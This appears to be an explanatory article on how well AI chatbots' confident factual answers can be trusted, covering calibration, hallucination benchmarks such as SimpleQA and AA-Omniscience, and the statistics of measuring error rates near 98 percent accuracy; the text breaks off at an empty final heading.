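# Calibration of AI chatbot answers: can confident factual statements be trusted as accuracy nears 98 percent?

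## What it means to trust a confident answer

An AI chatbot answers questions in ordinary prose using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Many people now ask chatbots factual questions they once would have looked up in a search engine or a reference book, such as when a tax rule changed or whether two medicines can be taken together. Most of the answers are correct, but most of the wrong ones also sound correct. Researchers who study calibration examine how well a system's signs of confidence, including an assured tone, match how often it is correct.

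Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions over a year. It answers every one in the same fluent, confident prose. Of the answers, 980 are right and 20 are wrong.

### How often, and which ones

The chatbot is right in 98 percent of these 1,000 answers, but a reader can know that rate without being able to tell which 20 answers are wrong. Google prints the line "AI responses may include mistakes" under the AI-written answers in its search results, as the technology news site The Decoder reports. The line is true, but it applies equally to the 980 correct answers and the 20 wrong ones, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

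One case illustrates how hard the second problem can be. In April 2026 the academic Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper. The summary said the paper had found that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth caught the error only through having written the paper. To anyone else the summary would have looked fine, and the precise percentage would, if anything, have made it more convincing. We cannot judge from one anecdote how common such errors are, but it shows how one of the 20 might look to a reader.

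The practical difference between the two kinds of knowledge is large. Suppose the person with 1,000 answers has time to check 50 of them against evidence independent of the chatbot before using them. If they pick at random, they will find one error on average and miss the other 19. Now suppose the chatbot had marked 50 answers as doubtful, and 18 of the 20 errors were among them. Checking those 50 would catch 18 errors and leave two among the other 950 answers. The chatbot gets 980 answers right in both cases, but marking the doubtful ones makes it easier to use well.

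### Where confidence shows

A chatbot can mark its doubtful answers only if something in the system differs between the answers it is likely to get right and the rest. Researchers look for that difference in three places.

The first place to look for a model's confidence is its internal probabilities. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. If "Canberra" gets 97 percent and "Sydney" gets 2, the model strongly favours "Canberra". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an early variation in which researchers had a model assess its own finished answer and used the probability it gave to the word "True" to measure its confidence. The second place is a number the model states in its reply, such as "80%". The third is wording, such as "I'm sure", "I think", "highly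 likely", or an assertion with no hedge.

These three need not agree. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, points out that a stated number is more generated text rather than a measurement. Training on human writing teaches a model how people talk when they are sure, which is different from how often they are right. The model's internal workings may also contain better information than its reply. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from those internal workings and then steers the stated number to match it. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold, which suggests that the internal estimate contained information missing from the stated number.

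A confident answer can mislead in two ways. Suppose a model's internal probabilities are 60 percent for 1911 and 40 percent for 1912, and it writes "It happened in 1911" without qualification. The sentence misrepresents the model's uncertainty, even if 1911 is correct. If a model instead puts 99 percent on 1911, writes the same sentence, and is wrong, the wording matches its internal confidence, but that confidence doesn't match the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls agreement between wording and internal confidence "faithful calibration". This is distinct from ordinary calibration, which concerns agreement with the facts, so a faithfully calibrated chatbot could still mislead people.

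Ordinary users normally see only the wording of an answer, because chatbots do not usually display their internal probabilities and tend to state a percentage only when asked. Displaying a number would not be enough, because people do not agree on what it means. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026), which combined interviews and a survey of 1,000 people with an experiment on 5,151, found that people interpret "AI confidence" in diverse and ambiguous ways. People also trust a chatbot more the more conversational it is, even when its information is wrong, according to research reported in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

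### Calibration and discrimination

A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 90 percent confidence, 90 percent are correct. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its stated confidence implies. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* gives the example of a model that tells a physician it is 95 percent confident in a diagnosis that it gets right only 40 percent of the time.

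Discrimination, in the technical sense, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee it. If the chatbot in the example attached "98 percent confident" to every one of its 1,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 98 percent of them are right, but the label would not help a user find the 20 wrong ones. Conversely, a chatbot that stated 60 percent confidence on each right answer and 50 percent on each wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a user who noticed the pattern could pick out every error.

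If a chatbot gets 980 of 1,000 answers right and marks 50 of the 1,000 as doubtful, it could give the two groups different confidence labels. Of the 50 doubtful answers, 32 are right and 18 are wrong, so an accurate label for that group would be 64 percent. For the other 950, it would be about 99.8 percent. These two labels are far more useful than a uniform 98 percent, even though the number of right answers is the same.

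A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". If the chatbot abstained on all 50 doubtful questions, it would withhold 18 wrong answers and 32 right ones. Only two false statements would reach the user, but accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, would drop from 98 percent to 94.8. Someone who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would prefer the one that doesn't abstain, even though it makes ten times as many false statements.

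A false statement like this, presented as fact, is called a hallucination. Illingworth's 27 percent is one example, and a wrong date or an invented quotation would be others. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, contrasts hallucinations with human misinformation, which researchers attribute to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive. A language model can produce a falsehood without any of these, because it generates text by predicting likely words, and a likely sentence can be false. Letting the model search the web reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them.

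### What "98 percent accurate" leaves out

The example assumes 20 errors. In practice, someone has to count them, and the result depends on choices that are seldom reported with the headline figure.

The choice of questions may matter most. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 news questions, each asked on the day of the news. Many of the chatbots scored above 90 percent on multiple-choice questions. They did worse in Hindi and much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong, as is presumably common when people ask about things they don't know. Developers also choose hard questions on purpose. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures errors on conversations where factual mistakes are especially likely, including ones that users had flagged as wrong,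 and warns that the resulting rates do not reflect everyday use. So a chatbot may make more errors on such a test than in everyday use, and a user with unusual questions may see more errors than the everyday average.

Accuracy also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. Many answers contain several claims, and one wrong claim can spoil an answer. If 1,000 answers each contained seven claims, and 2 percent of all claims were wrong and scattered at random, about 130 answers would contain an error. The chatbot would be 98 percent accurate by claim but 87 percent accurate by answer. In practice, OpenAI found that 12.7 percent of claims from o3, one of its models in use in 2025, were incorrect, while 22.0 percent of responses had at least one major incorrect claim.

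Access to web search changes the result again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9 percent of ChatGPT answers were free of errors with search and 88.0 percent without it, or 61 faulty answers per 1,000 against 120. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports a hallucination rate below 1 percent for this model with browsing, across five subject areas that included law and current events. Someone who read only one of these documents would get a very different idea of the model from someone who read only the other, but the figures do not contradict each other. The lower figure covers selected subjects, and the sentence that gives it does not specify whether the 1 percent refers to claims or to answers, although the document counts errors both ways.

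Finally, a person or another AI model has to grade the answers. OpenAI used models to find errors in GPT-5.2's answers and acknowledged that these models can make errors themselves. When a chatbot is right 98 times in 100, a grader that misjudges more than 2 answers in 100 makes more mistakes than the chatbot. Human graders are slower, so they tend to check fewer answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They judged the chatbots reliable on many of the questions but found that some chatbots presented outdated information as current. A grader with an old answer key would mark those answers correct.

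Graders also need a rule for what counts as right. In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) reports that 91 percent of the Google search summaries the company Oumi assessed contained the correct answer, but only 39 percent were correct and had every claim supported by the sources they cited. The 91 percent figure covers only the question asked, so a summary could name the right year, add a false detail, and still count as correct. Webb uses "hallucination" for any claim that the cited sources do not support, though such a claim may well be true. Oumi sells tools for this kind of checking, and Google objected that the test questions were unlike real searches and that the answer key contained mistakes.

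### Whether high accuracy makes checking less necessary

Calibration would matter little if people checked what they read, but they may check less as the answers get better. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people might stop fact-checking altogether if AI is accurate enough, often enough.

A more accurate chatbot could leave users with more undetected errors if they check its answers less often. In an invented example, an older chatbot gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong, and a wary user checks nine answers in ten. If checking always exposes an error, the user misses about 10. A newer chatbot gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong, but after months of finding almost no errors, the same user checks one answer in ten and misses about 18. Experiments would be needed to show whether real users relax this much.

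There is also a good case for not checking every answer. Hardly anyone phones the station to confirm a printed timetable, and doing so every time would be a waste of time. Illingworth reckons that asking for the original source behind an answer takes about two minutes. At that rate, checking all 1,000 answers would take more than 33 hours, or 100 minutes for each error found, which is absurd for questions about film release dates. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved. The alternatives to a chatbot also make mistakes. Users who skip the check are not necessarily naive. In the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), the Northwestern University researcher Nick Hagar says that people who get their news through AI "know the answers they are getting are not perfect". They still seem to prefer those answers to clicking through to the stories.

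Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers that the user could have caught with reasonable effort, so not every unchecked error is the user's failure. Believing a false film date is usually not over-reliance, but taking a wrong dose of medicine usually is when the correct dose is on the leaflet in the box.

The comparison with timetables has a weak point, though. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. One possible reason to agree is that the 20 wrong answers among the 1,000 come with no sign of doubt, whereas a pharmacist who is unsure will often hesitate or look something up, which can alert the customer.

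Augenstein found that people verify chatbot answers selectively, depending on the context. This seems sensible as long as they choose the right answers to check. Users can tell without the chatbot's help that a drug dose matters more than the date of a film, but most have only an answer's wording to help them guess whether it is likely to be wrong.

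## Counting right and wrong answers

A claim that a chatbot got 980 of 1,000 answers right depends on the questions, the answer key, and the rule for marking vague or half-right replies. SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in 2024 and other developers soon adopted, shows how researchers make these choices.

### Writing and marking the questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote its 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time, so an annotator could ask "what year" but not just "when". A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers agreed. To make sure the questions were hard, annotators saw how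 four OpenAI models answered each one as they wrote it, and had to start again unless at least one model answered incorrectly.

A language model compares each reply with the answer key and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer in the key is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, because it still contains a false claim, even though the claim is hedged. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with the grader on two.

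A count of right answers alone can misrepresent a model because it treats abstaining the same as answering wrongly. The "not attempted" label separates the two. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2 percent of the questions correctly and 60.8 percent incorrectly, and abstained on almost none. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 percent right, but it abstained on 35 percent and so made far fewer false statements. Its precision of stated answers, the share correct among the questions it answered, was 44.5 percent, compared with less than 40 percent for GPT-4o.

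SimpleQA also had faults. For example, 119 of its questions asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and many others. It also changed how numbers are graded. Asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, one model said 8,333 where the key had 8,282. The old grader marked this wrong, but the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges to the key raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, a gain that came from the grading and not from the model. The score is an average of accuracy and precision that leans towards the lower of the two.

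On the finished test, GPT-5 got 50.9 percent of all questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2 percent. Opus 4 scored lower because it attempted only about a third of the questions. When the models did answer, GPT-5 was right 53.8 percent of the time and Opus 4 was right 54.1 percent of the time.

### Three scores from the same answers

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports abstention and error more fully. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out the ambiguous and easy ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models under test have no web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

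Here the grader has four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in a unit it specifies. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the scores are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
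- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate can be high even for a model that makes few false statements.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions, so Fable 5.2 must get about 12 wrong. It answers the other 9 partially or declines them. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it did not get right, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57 percent. The published scores are rounded, so the true rate could be from about 51 to 63 percent. Leaving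 partial answers aside, its precision is 79 out of 91, or about 87 percent. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate might well conclude that most of its answers are false, when it gets about 12 in 100 questions wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium effort setting, has the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, 4 percent. The ranking's summary lists three accuracy results, and Carbon's is not among them, but its maximum can be estimated from the other scores. Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score can be no higher than 64. With a 4 percent hallucination rate, its accuracy is therefore at most about 65 percent. The table shows Carbon's figures at that maximum and, for comparison, at an accuracy of 50 percent.

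| Per 100 questions | Fable 5.2 | Carbon, if accuracy is 65 | Carbon, if accuracy is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 65 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Partial or abstained | 9 | 33.6 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate (share of replies that were not correct) | 57% | 4% | 4% |
| Precision of stated answers | 87% | 98% | 96% |
| Net score | 67 | 64 | 48 |

Carbon would be right in at most 98 of every 100 answers it stated, on questions too hard for most non-experts. It would reach that figure by leaving about a third of the questions without a full answer.

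Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Wei and colleagues suggested that testers choose the penalty to suit the use, and gave nine points as an example. With that penalty, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, while Carbon would score about 52 at its ceiling and 32 at an accuracy of 50. At its ceiling, Carbon would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer reached about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. Someone looking for leads to follow up might still prefer Fable 5.2 because it gives more right answers.

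A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In November 2025 that net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores on the two versions of the test are not strictly comparable, but the rise from 4.8 to 67 in a year probably understates the improvement, because the newer version dropped questions that had become too easy.

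Models have improved more by knowing more than by guessing less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks below only Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article on the model's release reports a hallucination rate of 59 percent, meaning that Astra gives a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it does not get right. Fable 5.2 holds the top three places for accuracy, the lowest of them at 77 percent, so Astra can get no more than 77 questions in 100 right. Of the remaining 23 or more, it answers at least about 14 wrongly. Training that rewards guessing is one likely reason.

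### Why hard tests understate everyday accuracy

A chatbot that fails a fifth of these questions may still answer nearly all everyday ones correctly, because test makers discard questions that are easy for models. Suppose they took the 1,000 questions in the running example and kept only those that at least one of four other chatbots got wrong. If 60 questions remained, including all 20 that the original chatbot misses, it would score 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, compared with 98 percent on the full set.

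In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that all the leading models in their filter had solved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also kept only questions that were still challenging for models, although it started with questions that reflected the interests of many users.

These tests also don't let models use a search engine. This helps researchers measure what a model has stored, but most people who ask a chatbot for an obscure date don't care whether it remembers the date or looks it up. Haas and colleagues found near-perfect performance when tools were allowed, on the same questions where the best model had scored 55 percent without them.

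In other ways a hard test is easier than daily use. Its questions are clear, have one answer and rarely contain a false premise, and in AA-Omniscience, models are told that they may abstain. A user who asks for the history of a local hospital will get several paragraphs, with many claims that could be wrong. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. A low score on a hard recall test is therefore weak evidence of poor everyday accuracy, but a high score does not show that a model's longer answers are accurate.

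### Errors in ChatGPT conversations

Developers can also measure errors on real questions from users. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it tested models on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. It found that 4.5 percent of the factual claims from gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before replying, were wrong, and that 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For gpt-5-main, the faster version, the figures were 9.6 and 11.6 percent.

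The figures for newer models are lower but harder to interpret. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent on an internal test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with 12.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies that the announcement had temporarily shown 2 and 9.4 percent instead. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and test run. That explanation is reasonable, but a variation of two points can halve a rate of 4 percent.

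Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model gave "barely any details" about this test, not even the number of questions. Without that number and a description of the questions, nobody can convert 4.2 percent into wrong answers per 1,000 conversations. The figure also doesn't contradict the 59 percent that Artificial Analysis reports for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because that rate is a percentage of only the questions the model failed to get right, on a test without search.

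When comparing model generations, it is safer to use figures from one report than to take one number from each of two reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. Its change log records that OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, after finding an error in the evaluation setup.

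### Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can type questions into a public product. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, by searching for the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports 85 percent accuracy in the first round and 91 percent in the second, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. Webb adds that the detailed Gemini 3 results come from the 1,609 searches for which Oumi could match every citation to an exact passage.

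The summaries became more accurate but harder to confirm. Oumi could compare both rounds directly on 158 searches. In the first round, 37 percent of the summaries gave the right answer but included at least one claim that their cited sources did not support. In the second, 56 percent did. Webb's breakdown shows that these are shares of all answers, although the Times article presents them as shares of the correct answers. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42 to 60 percent.

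In one search, Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages the summary cited, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who checked all three would have found no clear reason to correct the answer.

Oumi may have counted too many claims as unsupported. It compared each claim with the passages that the summary linked to, but Google's system may have drawn on other parts of those pages or on sources it did not list. At least one summary also contradicted a page it linked to. When asked for the date the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. Search makes near-perfect results possible on such questions, but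 a product with search may still misread a good source.

Google objected to the grader as well as to the questions and the answer key. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes a spokesperson complaining that the analysis "uses one AI to grade another". The complaint about the answer key has some basis, since Wei and colleagues themselves estimate that about 3 percent of SimpleQA questions are faulty. These faults could move the 91 percent figure by a few points but could not explain all the mistakes. Oumi did check the AI grader's judgements by hand, though for unsupported claims Webb cites a sample of only 25 correct summaries.

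Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", but insisted that outside tests are needed to avoid conflicts of interest. SimpleQA's questions were selected because models failed them, so ordinary searches are probably easier. This weakens the Times article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate also applies SimpleQA's error rate to all of Google's more than five trillion searches a year, including those that produce no AI summary. Oumi's test cannot establish the true number, which could still be very large.

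For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. That figure includes poor sourcing, missing context and failures to separate opinion from fact, so it is not an error rate, though it is often taken for one. Twenty percent of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as outdated information or invented details. The models are now more than a year old, and news is difficult for them because the right answer can change overnight.

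### From wrong claims to wrong answers

OpenAI and Oumi both counted errors by claim as well as by answer. If a share e of claims is wrong and errors are independent, an answer with n claims has a 1 − (1 − e)^n chance of containing at least one error. In the earlier example, with seven claims and a 2 percent error rate, that chance is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13 percent.

The formula assumes that errors within an answer are independent, which is rarely true. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name may get the birth year, university and employer all wrong. It may also take several claims from one bad web page, or make an early mistake and reason from it. With a 2 percent claim error rate, only 2 percent of answers would contain an error if every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, compared with 14 percent if no answer had more than one error.

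The table roughly compares two shares for each model, using OpenAI's 2025 figures. The first is the share of responses that would contain an error if errors were independent, calculated from the average number of claims per response. The second is the share in which OpenAI found a major error.

| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent | Responses with a major error, as measured |
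|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The measured shares are far lower, but much of the gap may arise because the last column counts only responses with major errors, while the fourth also includes responses with only minor ones. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from clustering.

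Oumi's data give a cleaner test of whether unsupported claims cluster, because Webb counts every one. Correct summaries contained about three claims each, and about 31 percent of those claims lacked support. If unsupported claims occurred independently, about 32 percent of the correct summaries would have full support, but 43 percent did. Clustering may not explain the whole difference, because summaries vary in length and short ones are more likely to have full support.

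When errors cluster, fewer answers contain errors than the formula predicts, but those that do contain more of them. A user who finds one wrong claim in an answer therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of it. For 98 percent of seven-claim answers to be free of errors, a developer would have to reduce the error rate to about one claim in 350 if errors were independent, but only to one in 50 if all seven claims were wrong whenever one was.

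## Showing that a system is right 98 percent of the time

The claim that a chatbot is right 98 percent of the time covers future questions as well as the ones it was tested on. This claim gets harder to support as accuracy rises. When only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, luck in the choice of questions, some mistakes in the answer key or a slightly careless grader can change the error count by half or more.

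### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example are a random sample from a much larger pool. In a second sample, the chatbot might get 14 questions wrong, or 27. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. With p = 0.98 and n = 1,000, it is 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so a quick estimate of the range for the true accuracy is 98 plus or minus 0.87, or 97.1 to 98.9 percent.

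The quick estimate is slightly too optimistic because it uses one standard error for the whole range, although scores vary more when accuracy is lower. The Wilson interval, a standard remedy, contains every true accuracy for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. At a true accuracy of 96.9 percent, the standard error is 0.55 points, so a score of 98 percent is about 1.96 standard errors too high. At 98.7 percent, the standard error is 0.36 points, so the same score is about 1.96 standard errors too low. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 96.9 to 98.7 percent, or from 13 to 31 wrong answers per 1,000.

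The interval narrows slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

| Questions | Right answers | 95 percent interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 93.0–99.4% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 96.9–98.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 97.7–98.3% |

Comparing two systems takes even more questions. A system that is right 98 percent of the time makes twice as many errors as one that is right 99 percent of the time, but a test can easily miss the difference. If each system answers its own n questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √((0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01)/n), or √(0.0295/n). To be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 percent chance of observing a gap that large, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Setting 0.01 equal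 to 2.80 × √(0.0295/n) gives n = 2.80² × 0.0295 / 0.01², or about 2,300 questions per system. With 1,000 questions each, the test would detect the difference only about 45 percent of the time.

Testers can sometimes use fewer questions by giving both systems the same ones and looking only at those that exactly one system gets wrong. In the best case, where the worse system also gets wrong every question that the better one gets wrong, about 800 questions are enough. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, this method doesn't reduce the number of questions needed.

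A tester needs about 150 right answers and no wrong ones to say with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 2 percent. If the true error rate were 2 percent, the chance of n right answers in a row would be 0.98^n, which falls to 5 percent when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148. More generally, after n right answers and no wrong ones, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. Thirty answers without a mistake therefore rule out only error rates above about 10 percent, and supporting a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake.

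If the chatbot makes one error, showing that its error rate is below 2 percent takes about 240 questions instead of 150. Even a chatbot with a true accuracy of 99 percent has only a 22 percent chance of answering 150 questions without a mistake, so it would usually fail the 150-question test despite being accurate enough.

All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 questions cover 250 topics, with four questions on each, and that a chatbot that gets one question wrong is more likely to get the others on that topic wrong. If the correlation within a topic is 0.5, the test is only as informative as one with 1,000 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 400 independent questions, and the interval widens to 96.1–99.0 percent.

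### Mistakes in the answer key

Adding more questions to a test does not correct for errors in its answer key. If 3 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 97 percent, because it loses the mark on every question where the key is wrong. A system with a true accuracy of 98 percent scores about 95 percent.

Most of the answers that such a test marks wrong are right. If 30 of 1,000 questions have faulty answer keys, a chatbot that answers 980 correctly would lose marks on about 49, and about 29 of those answers would be right. The test can still rank two systems correctly, since this chatbot would score about 95 percent and one with 99 percent accuracy would score about 96, but the scores would greatly overstate how often either one is wrong.

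Measured rates suggest that 3 percent, which Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, is at the low end. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked questions from a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects whose scores developers had quoted for years, and estimated that 6.5 percent contained an error. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked. Their count includes wrong answer keys, unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer.

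Harder tests may well have more errors in their answer keys, because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers later put the rate of expert disagreement on a similar group of questions at about 18 percent. On either figure, a model could get a near-perfect score on those questions only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because the test was in its training data.

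The easiest repair is to recheck only the answers marked wrong. In the example, a careful person could recheck all 49 in a day or two. But this restores only the marks that the chatbot lost unfairly. Where the chatbot and the key share a mistake, perhaps because both rely on the same bad web page, the answer counts as right and nobody rechecks it. The corrected score therefore tends to be too high. An outside audit of the whole key would avoid that bias, though it takes far more work. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

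### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can err in two directions, by failing a right answer or by passing a wrong one. Let h be the hit rate, the share of right answers that the grader marks right, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it also marks right. If the true accuracy is a, the observed score s is

s = a × h + (1 − a) × f

and solving for a gives

a = (s − f) / (h − f)

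Suppose a grader passes 99 percent of right answers (its hit rate) and 10 percent of wrong ones (its false-pass rate). In the running example, it passes about 970 of the 980 right answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so the chatbot scores 97.2 percent. The formula gives the true accuracy as (0.972 − 0.10) / (0.99 − 0.10) = 0.98. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

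In practice, a tester has the observed score and must estimate the system's true accuracy from it. The table shows what an observed score of 98 percent would imply about true accuracy with four different graders.

| Hit rate | False-pass rate | True accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 20 |
| 100% | 30% | 97.1% | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | 98.9% | 11 |
| 98% | 10% | 100% | 0 |

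Near 98 percent accuracy, the grader's hit rate (the share of right answers it passes) matters far more than its false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers it passes), because there are so many more right answers to misjudge. A grader that passes nearly a third of all wrong answers raises the estimate by less than one point. A grader that fails two of every 100 right answers would give a flawless chatbot a score of 98.

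Using the correction requires estimates of h and f, which come from comparing the grader's marks with careful human judgements on a sample of replies. These estimates therefore have sampling error too. Wei and colleagues disagreed with SimpleQA's grader on two of 300 replies. If those replies were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the disagreement rate would run from about 0.2 to 2.4 percent. Estimating a hit rate of 99 percent to within half a point would take about 1,500 human judgements of right answers.

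The grader is often an older model than the ones it marks. Scale AI, which helped to create Humanity's Last Exam, has marked it with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025. Comparing a reply with a key is much easier than answering the question, so using an older model matters less than it might seem. But the grader would rarely notice when the key is wrong. If the human reviewers look up the facts themselves instead of relying on the key, the measured hit rate also reflects errors in the key, and one correction accounts for both key and grader errors. With 3 percent of keys wrong and an otherwise perfect grader, the hit rate h is 0.97 and f is close to zero, so an observed score of 95.1 percent is corrected to 98 percent.

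### Asking the same question again

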